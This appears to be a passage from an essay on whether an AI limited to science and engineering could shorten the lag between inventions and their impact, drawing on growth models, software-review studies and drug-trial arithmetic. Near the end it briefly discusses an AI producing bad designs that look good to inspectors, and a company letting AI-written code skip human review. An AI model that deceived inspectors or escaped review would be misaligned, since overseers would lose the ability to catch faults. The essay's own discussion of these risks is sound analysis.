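| How many times faster the knowledge work gets | New lag (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 15.25 | 2.6 |
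| No limit | 15 | 2.7 |

Doubling the speed of the knowledge part saves 12.5 years. Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves only another 2.25 years, so at that point finishing the factories three years sooner would save more time.

The maximum speed-up depends entirely on the ratio of K to C, which historians can only estimate. If missing knowledge caused 40 of the 42 years that the Royal Navy took to adopt lemon juice, the maximum is 21-fold. If constraints caused ten of those years, it is about fourfold. For electric motors in American factories after 1900, where the two delays were roughly equal, it is about twofold.

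### Two delays at once

People often work on the knowledge and physical problems at the same time. In the early 1900s, toolmakers were redesigning their machines for electric motors while power companies were extending their networks. A factory that needs both has to wait for whichever takes longer.

Suppose a factory needs both tools, which will take the toolmakers 10 years, and power, which will take the power companies 15. Giving the toolmakers a perfect design on the first day saves no time, because the factory still has no power until year 15. If the toolmakers had needed 25 years, the same design would save 10 years, because the factory could start in year 15 instead of year 25.

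This makes it hard to say what share of a delay each cause accounts for. If both jobs take 15 years, speeding up only one saves nothing, but speeding up both could save all 15. Each cause then accounts for 0 percent of the delay if its share is measured by the time saved from removing it alone.

The shares can also add up to more than 100 percent. Old wiring caused a nineteen-year delay for the lamp that didn't fit existing sockets. Knowing how to make a lamp that fit would have removed the whole delay, and so would already having the right wiring in every home. Each cause therefore accounts for 100 percent of the delay, and the shares total 200 percent.

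Knowledge delay and constraint delay always add up to the whole lag, but the constraint delay isn't the time that removing the constraints would save. In the example with 10 and 15 years, the constraint delay is 15 years, but instant power would save only five. For the same reason, other causes could have been responsible for much more than four years of the real delay, even though the transition in Atkeson and Kehoe's model fell from 46 years to 4 without learning.

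### Waiting for old factories to wear out

When a new design spreads only as old factories retire, finishing it later delays its spread by the same amount. Suppose factories last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, so a fortieth of them retire each year, and owners always replace them with the best design available. A new design that is ready in year 0 will be in half of all factories by year 20. If engineers don't finish it until year 20, it will reach half only in year 40, because owners will have spent the first 20 years building more factories of the old kind, the last of which will close in year 60.

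Having the design at the start therefore saves the full 20 years, even though factories wear out no faster. If the industry grows 3 percent a year and uses the new design for all added capacity, the design reaches half adoption about 12 years after it is ready, instead of 20.

When companies build in waves, a short knowledge delay can postpone adoption by much more than its own length. Suppose an industry builds all its factories in year 5 and replaces them in year 45. A design that is ready in year 6 has to wait 39 years, but finishing the research two years earlier would get it into the year 5 factories and bring adoption forward by 40 years. The ceiling of 1 + K/C doesn't apply because it assumes that the constraint delay stays the same length whenever the research ends.

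### Bottlenecks inside research

So far, we have assumed that the AI speeds up all the knowledge work equally, which is unrealistic. If 10 of the 25 years of knowledge work are spent waiting for experiments, and the AI speeds up only the other 15 years by a factor of ten, the lag falls from 40 years to 26.5 instead of 17.5.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) offers a more general way to calculate this. It treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

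A number, θ, measures the strength of the bottlenecks, with lower values meaning stronger ones. It determines which kind of average turns the outputs of all the tasks into a rate of progress. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and the output of one rises to a million. With θ = 1, which gives an ordinary average, the rate of progress rises about 500,000-fold. With θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean, it less than doubles.

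In Jones's model, AI multiplies the rate of progress by:

[λ^(−b) · s · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here λ is how many times more productive machines become, and γ is the share of tasks they do at the start. The letter s now stands for the share of the budget spent on machines, and ρ is the fraction of the tasks people do today that they still do afterwards.

Jones's main example has θ = −1, so b is ½. Machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the budget. Suppose machines become ten times as productive and AI takes over 80 percent of the human tasks, so ρ is 0.2. The first term is 0.316 × ⅓ × 1.8, or about 0.19. The second is 0.2 × ⅔, or about 0.13. Their sum is 0.323. Raising that to the power of −2 gives 9.6, so research goes nearly ten times faster.

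With infinitely productive machines, the first term disappears and only the remaining human tasks matter:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over (percent) | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 |
| 25 | 4 |
| 50 | 9 |
| 80 | 56 |
| 90 | 225 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are mental, than in drug development or particle physics.

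The figures in the table are on the high side because they are based on the assumption that every machine, including the centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. Jones finds that if AI improves only half of the machine tasks, the 2.25 in the first row falls to 1.44. The same calculation reduces the 225 in the last row to about 18.

They also assume that money can speed up the remaining tasks. In the first row, tasks that used a third of the budget become free, which alone would make research 1.5 times faster. The laboratory then spends the savings on the remaining tasks, making them 1.5 times faster too, for a total speedup of 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5). Hiring more technicians can speed up some tasks, but it can't shorten a 52-week treatment period to 35 weeks. Where the remaining tasks have fixed durations like this, 1.5 is the better estimate.

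The value of θ is uncertain. Jones takes −1 as typical from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study looked at differences between people on a team, not between machines. His other, less formal evidence is that computers can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

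Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) use a milder assumption in *AI in Science*. They divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. Making one stage ten times as productive therefore makes the whole ten times as productive, and there is no limit to the gain from improving a single stage. But they warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back overall progress for a long time, and a harmonic mean would represent that kind of bottleneck better.

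### Weak links in the economy

Faster research in one field does not speed up the whole economy by the same amount. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks limit each field and slow fields limit the economy. He adds that a modest gain in annual growth would still matter a great deal. Over 150 years, productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year multiplies living standards by about 15, and growth of 2.6 percent multiplies them by about 47.

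The economist Charles Jones examines the second bottleneck in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI could well raise this rate eventually, but that "weak links", the essential tasks machines can't yet do, will delay most of the gain. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay, writing on the blog Conversable Economist, takes this to mean modest effects on growth for a decade or two, and adds that better health could matter more to people than the extra output.

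Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This time s is the share of the economy's costs spent on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

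Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5, infinite free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that mental work people could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of the economy. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by 50 percent with σ = 0.5, and by 19 percent (they give 18) with their preferred σ of 0.3. With σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. These calculations leave everyone else's work unchanged and don't move the displaced workers into other jobs.

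Their full model lets automation spread to more tasks and speed up the discovery of new ideas. They run it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

| | Machines improve as they have across American business | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people (percentage points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 |
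| Long-run result | Income 13 percent above its old trend in 2060 | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The first column is less certain than it looks. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, their estimate would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their results have also changed between versions of the paper. They put the gain in 2060 at 19 percent in an earlier version, so people who quote different versions may only appear to disagree.

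Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. But people who accept the idea can still make very different forecasts. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does. In the modest scenario of an Anthropic Institute working paper by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by then and the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

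All these figures depend on guesses about how many tasks AI will take over and when. Software development offers some actual measurements.

### Programmers with AI

Programmers save their work in small batches of changes called commits. When they finish a piece of work, they submit a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check the code and add it to the project. From time to time they package the project into a release for users.

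In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of AI that completes lines of code, agents that write code alongside developers, and agents that work alone.

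| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which implies strong bottlenecks. Across the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

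The number of lines of code probably overstates the gain, because AI can produce long-winded code. The number of releases may understate it, since a release can contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

Code review shows how such a bottleneck forms. Suppose reviewers can check 100 pull requests a week, and programmers who used to submit 90 now submit 180. The backlog grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 800, and a new request waits eight weeks for review, so each piece of work takes longer than it did before the programmers sped up.

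*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests written by AI took 22 percent longer from start to finish than others, after allowing for their size and author. Reviewers also left about 9 percent more comments on them. The share of all requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company kept up by letting more work skip its human reviewers, who weren't getting any faster.

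*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that pull requests are outpacing reviewers at many organisations. Some developers now see human review as the obstacle, and the software company StrongDM forbids human review of code written by its agents. Other developers think a person must remain accountable for every change. Skipping review removes the queue immediately, but the company may find the mistakes later.

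### From software to factories

The software studies are good evidence that when one step gets much faster, the next can absorb most of the gain. The same should be true of factories, where a faster designer still has to wait for someone to test and build the design. But the size of the effect won't carry over, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

A science-and-engineering AI might speed up factory output even less than coding tools have sped up software releases, because factories have constraints that software mostly lacks. A manufacturer has to buy steel and equipment for every new plant, while a company can copy a finished program for almost nothing. Mistakes are also harder to fix in a building than in code, which a programmer can restore minutes after a bad change. A French mill owner with badly placed walls had to live with them or start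 again.

In another way, the bottleneck may be worse in software than it would be in engineering. Much of the delay in a release comes from checking whether the code does what people want. An engineer can often find out whether a beam will hold by calculating it or by loading the beam until it breaks, so the checking may depend less on people's judgement.

The studies also cover only the first few years of these tools. AT&T took decades to adapt its business to automatic switches, and software companies have only begun to change how they check code, so releases could still catch up.

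## What a science-and-engineering AI could shorten, and what it would leave

The argument that an AI confined to science and engineering could speed up progress, while leaving society its usual time to adjust, rests on four claims:

1. Much of the lag between past inventions and their impact came from missing knowledge.
2. The missing knowledge was scientific or technical.
3. Supplying it early would have shortened the whole lag.
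4. The remaining constraints would have stayed as they were.

All four have some support in the history of steam, hybrid corn, penicillin and electric factories. But the best-known writers on how fast AI could change the world would each dispute at least one. These writers mostly have in mind general AI systems, which know a great deal about people, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to an AI restricted to science and engineering.

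### How much of progress waits for an idea

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a shortage of good ideas holds back much of biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. If it made these discoveries ten times as often, biologists could get the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

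Amodei thinks cleverness is scarce, since the same few people often make several of these discoveries and many came from small projects that nobody expected much from. He adds that some came years later than they could have, such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on a bacterial defence against viruses. He says biologists had known about that defence since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

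The history of CRISPR supports him less than he suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA but did not know what they did. In 2005, after sequencing many more genomes, biologists matched the stretches between the repeats to viruses, and in 2007 they confirmed that bacteria used these stretches for defence. An experiment in 2012 turned the system into a programmable cutting tool. By the counterfactual test, all 25 years were knowledge delay. But an AI in 1987 would have had to discover that knowledge, and many of the genomes it needed had not yet been sequenced. It might have saved most of the five years after 2007 and some of the twenty before.

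Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research matters as much as Amodei thinks. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that private research added 0.2 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and that public research added about the same. Output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 percent a year, so research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. Extra capital accounts for about half. The rest includes better management, practice and the spread of existing methods.

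Erdil and Barnett's estimate of a fifth is probably too low, because research also leads companies to buy more machines by making machines worth buying. In the standard growth model, with their weight of 0.6 on labour, a 0.4 percent rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 percent. Research would then explain about 35 percent of the growth. Better management and practice are also knowledge, but they don't come from laboratories. So their figures are compatible with a large knowledge delay, but they suggest that scientists could have supplied only part of the missing knowledge.

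They do think that an AI that automated all research and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they claim that automating ordinary work would be worth more.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their figures but expects companies to automate AI research early, because researchers are expensive and, unlike in surgery, one brilliant success can make up for many failures. A commenter adds that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on output would suggest.

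### What an engineer has to know about people

Even in research, much of the work involves other people. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that an AI could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the six, standardising doses and manufacturing procedures, is mainly technical. The others are teaching, writing papers, applying for grants, advising doctors, and conferring with health officials. A science-and-engineering AI would probably be bad at several of the tasks that are easiest for a general chatbot. Scientists could keep doing these themselves, but then the AI would save them less time.

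The same mixture turns up in most practical fields:

| Field | What measurement and calculation can settle | What depends on how people think and behave |
|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics | Reach, grip strength, glare, noise | Which warning a tired operator will ignore |
| Medicine | How a drug binds, how fast the liver clears it | Pain, mood, whether patients keep taking the pills |
| Training | The movements a task requires | Which mistakes beginners make, which explanation helps |
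| Work organisation | Machine speeds, distances, stocks of parts | What pay people accept, whose orders they follow |

Medicine shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of delay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

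The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect an infection, so the program was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. An engineer who knows how bacteria behave may miss this mistake unless they also know how doctors behave. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because hospital records are full of doctors' decisions, and an AI that learns from the records will learn something about doctors too.

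People can give the AI some of the knowledge it lacks as numerical requirements. A safety engineer can specify that 95 percent of adults must be able to reach the stop button and that the blade must halt within a fifth of a second. The AI can work to those numbers without knowing why anyone would panic, but somebody has to think of the requirements first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying what a machine should do to become a larger part of human work as AI improves, because specification is already a surprisingly large part of commissioning software.

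In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, describe a further difficulty from their own jobs, where experts often had good answers that nobody had written down. A general AI might get these answers by working alongside the experts and asking questions. A science-and-engineering AI could study a machine's sensor readings, but it couldn't watch the machine's operator without also learning about the operator.

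### What the restriction costs

The most obvious drawback of keeping an AI ignorant of people is all the work it can't do. Erdil and Barnett estimate that American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Much of the work people are paid for is selling, managing, teaching, caring and negotiating. If Erdil and Barnett are right that the largest gains will come from automating ordinary jobs, a company that built a science-and-engineering AI would give up most of its possible revenue. Safety would have to be worth a lot to the company, or to a government that paid for it.

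The restriction also rules out some science. Amodei expects powerful AI to cure most mental illness by four routes: ordinary molecular biology, tools for measuring and altering neurons, theories of how the brain computes, and better behavioural treatments. A restricted AI could contribute to the molecular biology and help design the tools. It could not develop a good theory of how the human brain computes or understand why a treatment for addiction works, because both require a model of humans.

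In engineering, restricting what the AI knows about people would mostly mean more rounds of testing with them. Suppose an AI designs a control panel in an hour, and operators then need two weeks to try it out and report what is wrong. If the AI knows nothing about operators and needs five rounds, the panel takes ten weeks. An AI that could predict most of their complaints might need two rounds, or four weeks. Both are much faster than a team of people who need a month for each design, so in this invented case the restriction adds six weeks but keeps most of the gain in speed.

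We would lose less by using a science-and-engineering AI instead of a general one if general AI also turned out to be a poor judge of what people need. Agrawal and colleagues include in judgment the ability to weigh conflicting aims and to understand how an outcome would affect people's feelings, and they assume that this will remain difficult for AI for about ten years. Scientists would then have to supply the judgment whichever kind of AI they used. In Duraisamy's example, they would have to decide how to weigh a drug's effectiveness against its side effects, its price and how many patients can get it.

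A less obvious drawback is that developers would have to discard most of the text that general systems learn from, which might make the AI worse at engineering too. Researchers could measure any loss by training two models of the same size, one on all the text and one on only the technical material, and giving both the same engineering problems. For a fair comparison, they would also have to account for there being less technical text.

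Some researchers want to restrict what an AI does instead of what it knows. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own, according to Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, and Stuart Russell also favours systems that only answer questions. Such an AI could know about tired operators and frightened patients, so it would avoid most of the drawbacks above. But it could also know what makes a bad plan look good, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's reason for leaving out knowledge of people.

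### What AI had contributed by late 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the most successful scientific AI and the closest to a science-and-engineering AI. It predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its parts. Its developers have released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and Manyika, who leads AI research teams, reports that more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. AlphaFold shows that an AI can do valuable science without a model of humans, but it answers only one kind of question. An AI that could have helped Pfizer would have needed knowledge of moulds, tanks, pumps and foam.

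AlphaFold also depended on decades of slow work. Duraisamy guesses that scientists spent the equivalent of 100,000 years of doctoral research producing the data AlphaFold learned from. AI weather models learned from a record that meteorologists had built with sensors and simulations over more than fifty years. An AI has much less to work with where nobody has collected such data.

A predicted protein shape is unconfirmed until someone checks it in a laboratory. The chemist David Baker and his team went beyond prediction and used AI to design new proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Other researchers can make and test these proteins, and Manyika reports that the share that stick is orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. Weather forecasts get a stricter test, because anyone can compare them with the next day's weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range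 Weather Forecasts put an AI model into daily service in February 2025.

Drugs have the longest road from paper to use, and none that AI discovered or designed had yet reached full FDA approval.

Materials research shows the risk of counting results too early. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, with AI helping to plan the recipes. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots had mixed and heated real powders, so the dispute was over whether the laboratory had correctly identified the products. Manyika acknowledges that many claims about AI for science have been overstated, including breakthroughs in simulation that did not hold up in reality.

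In mathematics, the final product is a paper, and a computer can often check the proof. According to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, AI models had begun to make progress on unsolved problems by January 2026. Duraisamy guesses that AI could make mathematics about ten times faster, because thinking and routine calculation take up perhaps 90 percent of the effort. For commercial aircraft, he guesses a speedup of about 1.4 times. Engineers still have to build prototypes and fly them for thousands of hours, and airlines have to replace their fleets.

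The AI systems that solve mathematical problems and write software are mostly general systems trained on human text. Their success is only indirect evidence of what a restricted AI could do, because a restricted AI might reason less well. The evidence may be better for mathematics than for engineering, since a proof seldom depends on knowing what a human operator will do.

### Would the whole lag get shorter?

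Amodei does not think that intelligence can do everything at once. He names five factors that limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow no faster for a clever observer
- a need for data
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that these limits would make such an AI nearly useless. He thinks the useful question is how much, and how soon, being smarter would help with a particular task.

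His forecast for biology still depends on the limits easing. At the pace of 2025, a drug takes about ten years to get through trials. A drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would finish just as Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years ended, and any drug the AI discovered later would finish after it. So even if he is right about the pace of discovery, patients would see few of the results within that period unless trials became much faster.

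He expects them to. He argues that many trials are slow because companies have to measure carefully whether a drug that barely works is better than nothing. Sample-size calculations support this. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that raises recovery to 55 percent, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raises recovery to 80 percent, the trial needs only about 36 in each group. At 50 recruits a month, recruitment would take more than five years for the weaker drug and about six weeks for the stronger one.

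Amodei thinks a good drug could go from start to finish in about a year, and that the Covid-19 vaccines should have taken about two months instead of nine. Two months seems too optimistic for a vaccine. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, which would have left only about a month to look for harms after the second. The trial also couldn't finish until enough people had caught the virus. 72 patients are far too few to reveal a side effect that harms one person in a thousand.

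Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. They argue that progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved by a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of bad cars on the road.

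A science-and-engineering AI would save the most time where good simulations already exist or where it can write them. A designer of radio antennas can simulate a million of them overnight and trust most of the results. A simulation of a new biological process may leave out whatever goes wrong in practice, so engineers have to collect data from the factory, only as fast as it runs.

Ramani and Wang make a similar point about the whole economy. They imagine one that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If writing becomes 100 times faster and construction doesn't change, output may only double, because people still want buildings. They also quote Clancy's warning that automating most of the steps in invention may bring no acceleration at all, where acceleration means growth that keeps getting faster. A lag can shrink from 40 years to 20 without acceleration of that kind, and the case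 for a science-and-engineering AI depends only on the shorter lag.

Some of Ramani and Wang's technical evidence now looks weaker. In 2023 they considered it significant that OpenAI had no immediate plan to train GPT-5, which it released in 2025. Their social evidence has held up better. The technology to replace at least part of London Underground drivers' work has existed for decades, so AI isn't needed to invent it, yet the drivers earn close to twice the national median.

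In 2026 Amodei put more weight on how long adoption takes. In January he predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years but would take a while to spread through society, so he expected it to displace only half of entry-level office workers within five years (Fortune, 2026). The next month he told an interviewer that he was confident about the technology but less certain when the economic returns would come (Fortune, 2026).

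His critics have changed their views less. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and say this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual start would not prove that AI is like earlier technologies. That is a fair warning about using steam and electricity as a guide, because they show how long learning took when only people were doing it.

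### Constraints that loosen

Amodei expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and then to find ways around the obstacles. If he is right, the constraints would not stay as they were, and the AI would shorten some of the delays it was expected to leave unchanged.

One way round a constraint is to improve what is already built. A company that wants to carry more electricity between two cities can build a second power line, but permission and construction may take a decade. The existing line can carry only so much current because its wires heat up and sag as the current increases. Wires with a carbon-fibre core sag much less, so the company can hang them on the same towers and carry up to about twice the power. This purely technical invention avoids most of the delay caused by planning laws and landowners.

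Parts that fit existing equipment work the same way, as the lamp for old sockets would have. So do machines that take less skill to use, such as the automated defibrillator. Someone who designs for old buildings and untrained users can often shorten the wait without anyone changing the rules. To do this, the AI mostly needs facts about things like sockets and towers, and only a little knowledge of people.

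Faster tests could save even more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei listed steps in drug testing that AI might replace or shorten, and urged regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept. The table shows some of these steps, with a reason for caution about each.

| Slow step | What AI might offer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for poisons in several animal species | Predictions of toxicity | A new kind of molecule may harm the body in a new way |
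| Trying a wide range of doses | A better first guess at the dose | Patients may vary more than the data suggest |
| Recruiting an untreated group | A comparison group built from existing records | Trial volunteers may differ from the patients in the records |
| Waiting years for the final outcome | An earlier sign that stands in for it | The sign may improve while the patient does not |

The comparison group would be the hardest of these for a science-and-engineering AI, because medical records reflect who goes to a doctor and who takes the prescribed pills. Predicting toxicity would be easier because it is mostly chemistry and biology. In either case, the time saved depends on regulators, who would have to compare many predictions with the results of real trials before accepting them.

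### Queues that get longer

Having many more good designs could also make the constraints worse. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the system. His 2024 essay focused much more on how trials would go faster for good drugs.

Waits can become long even when a system has spare capacity. Suppose a station tests new designs one at a time and can finish 50 a year on average, but arrivals and test lengths vary at random. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time a design spends at the station, in years, is 1/(50 − the number arriving each year). That is about five weeks with 40 arrivals a year, ten weeks with 45, and a full year with 49. Above 50, the queue keeps growing until somebody builds another station or designers send fewer designs.

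An AI could lengthen the queue for clinical trials by proposing more drugs, or shorten it by choosing better ones. Companies now put about 100 drugs into trials for every 12 that reach patients. If an AI doubled the number of drugs entering trials and changed nothing else, hospitals would have to run twice as many trials. If half the drugs it proposed reached patients, companies would need to test only 24 to get the same 12. So far, AI-discovered drugs have not clearly done better than others in Phase II trials.

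Construction could become a bottleneck too, since a chemical company with ten good plant designs still has to find welders and concrete for each. Rapid progress also gives investors a reason to wait. American farmers had less reason to buy a tractor when they expected a better one next year, and Pfizer hesitated to build penicillin tanks that a new process might make worthless. If an AI improved factory designs every few months, each owner would have to decide whether to build now or wait for the next version. Cheap, short-lived equipment would reduce this problem, but a steelworks has to earn back its cost over decades.

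General AI can also add to queues. Ramani and Wang quote a journalist's remark that GPT-4 could help an opponent of a building project write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which officials then have to answer. A science-and-engineering AI would be much less useful for this, because a good objection depends on knowing what worries planners. In this respect, restricting AI to science and engineering would help new designs get built.

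### Is the remaining delay useful?

Constraints on new medicines lead to deaths when they delay a good drug and prevent deaths when they stop a bad one. Suppose a good drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a bad one would kill 20,000 people before doctors noticed, and another year of trials would tell them apart. If one drug in ten is bad, the extra year leads to an average of 9,000 deaths per drug and prevents 2,000. If half are bad, it leads to 5,000 deaths and prevents 10,000.

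Better designs therefore make long checks less worthwhile. But regulators can't know that only one in ten of an AI's drugs is bad until they have tested many of them, so they couldn't safely relax the long checks at first.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the delay largely as protection. They argue that many of the limits on AI systems' power are and should be external to those systems, and that the long path from a new capability to its effects gives people many chances to shape those effects. They also think societies should not allow rapid growth in experiments on people. Amodei worries more that regulators will hold up the medicines and materials AI produces than that they will let bad ones through, though he wants stricter rules for AI itself, including the power to block dangerous models.

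Much of the waiting, such as the months spent finding patients for a trial, could be cut without reducing safety. But time spent watching treated patients or running a pilot plant can reveal faults. That time is most valuable for things that are hard to undo, such as a dam or a gene that spreads through a wild population, and least valuable for things that are easy to remove, such as a lamp.

Keeping the AI ignorant of people could make this checking more effective. If Kumar and Garrabrant are right, a bad design from such an AI would pass inspection only by accident, so inspectors would learn more from each hour of work. Inspections might then be shorter, which would make up for some of the time spent on the extra rounds with operators that the restriction requires.

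Computer chips are the hardest case, because designing them is a technical problem and better chips make it easier to build other, unrestricted AI systems. This illustrates Hubinger's worry that a science-and-engineering AI could speed up the arrival of systems it can't help make safe. Erdil and Barnett think that faster AI research would soon run short of computing power, and that companies would then have to do the physical work of obtaining more chips. Safety researchers would have more time while companies waited for new factories. But an AI that designed chips to get more computing out of existing factories would take away some of that time.
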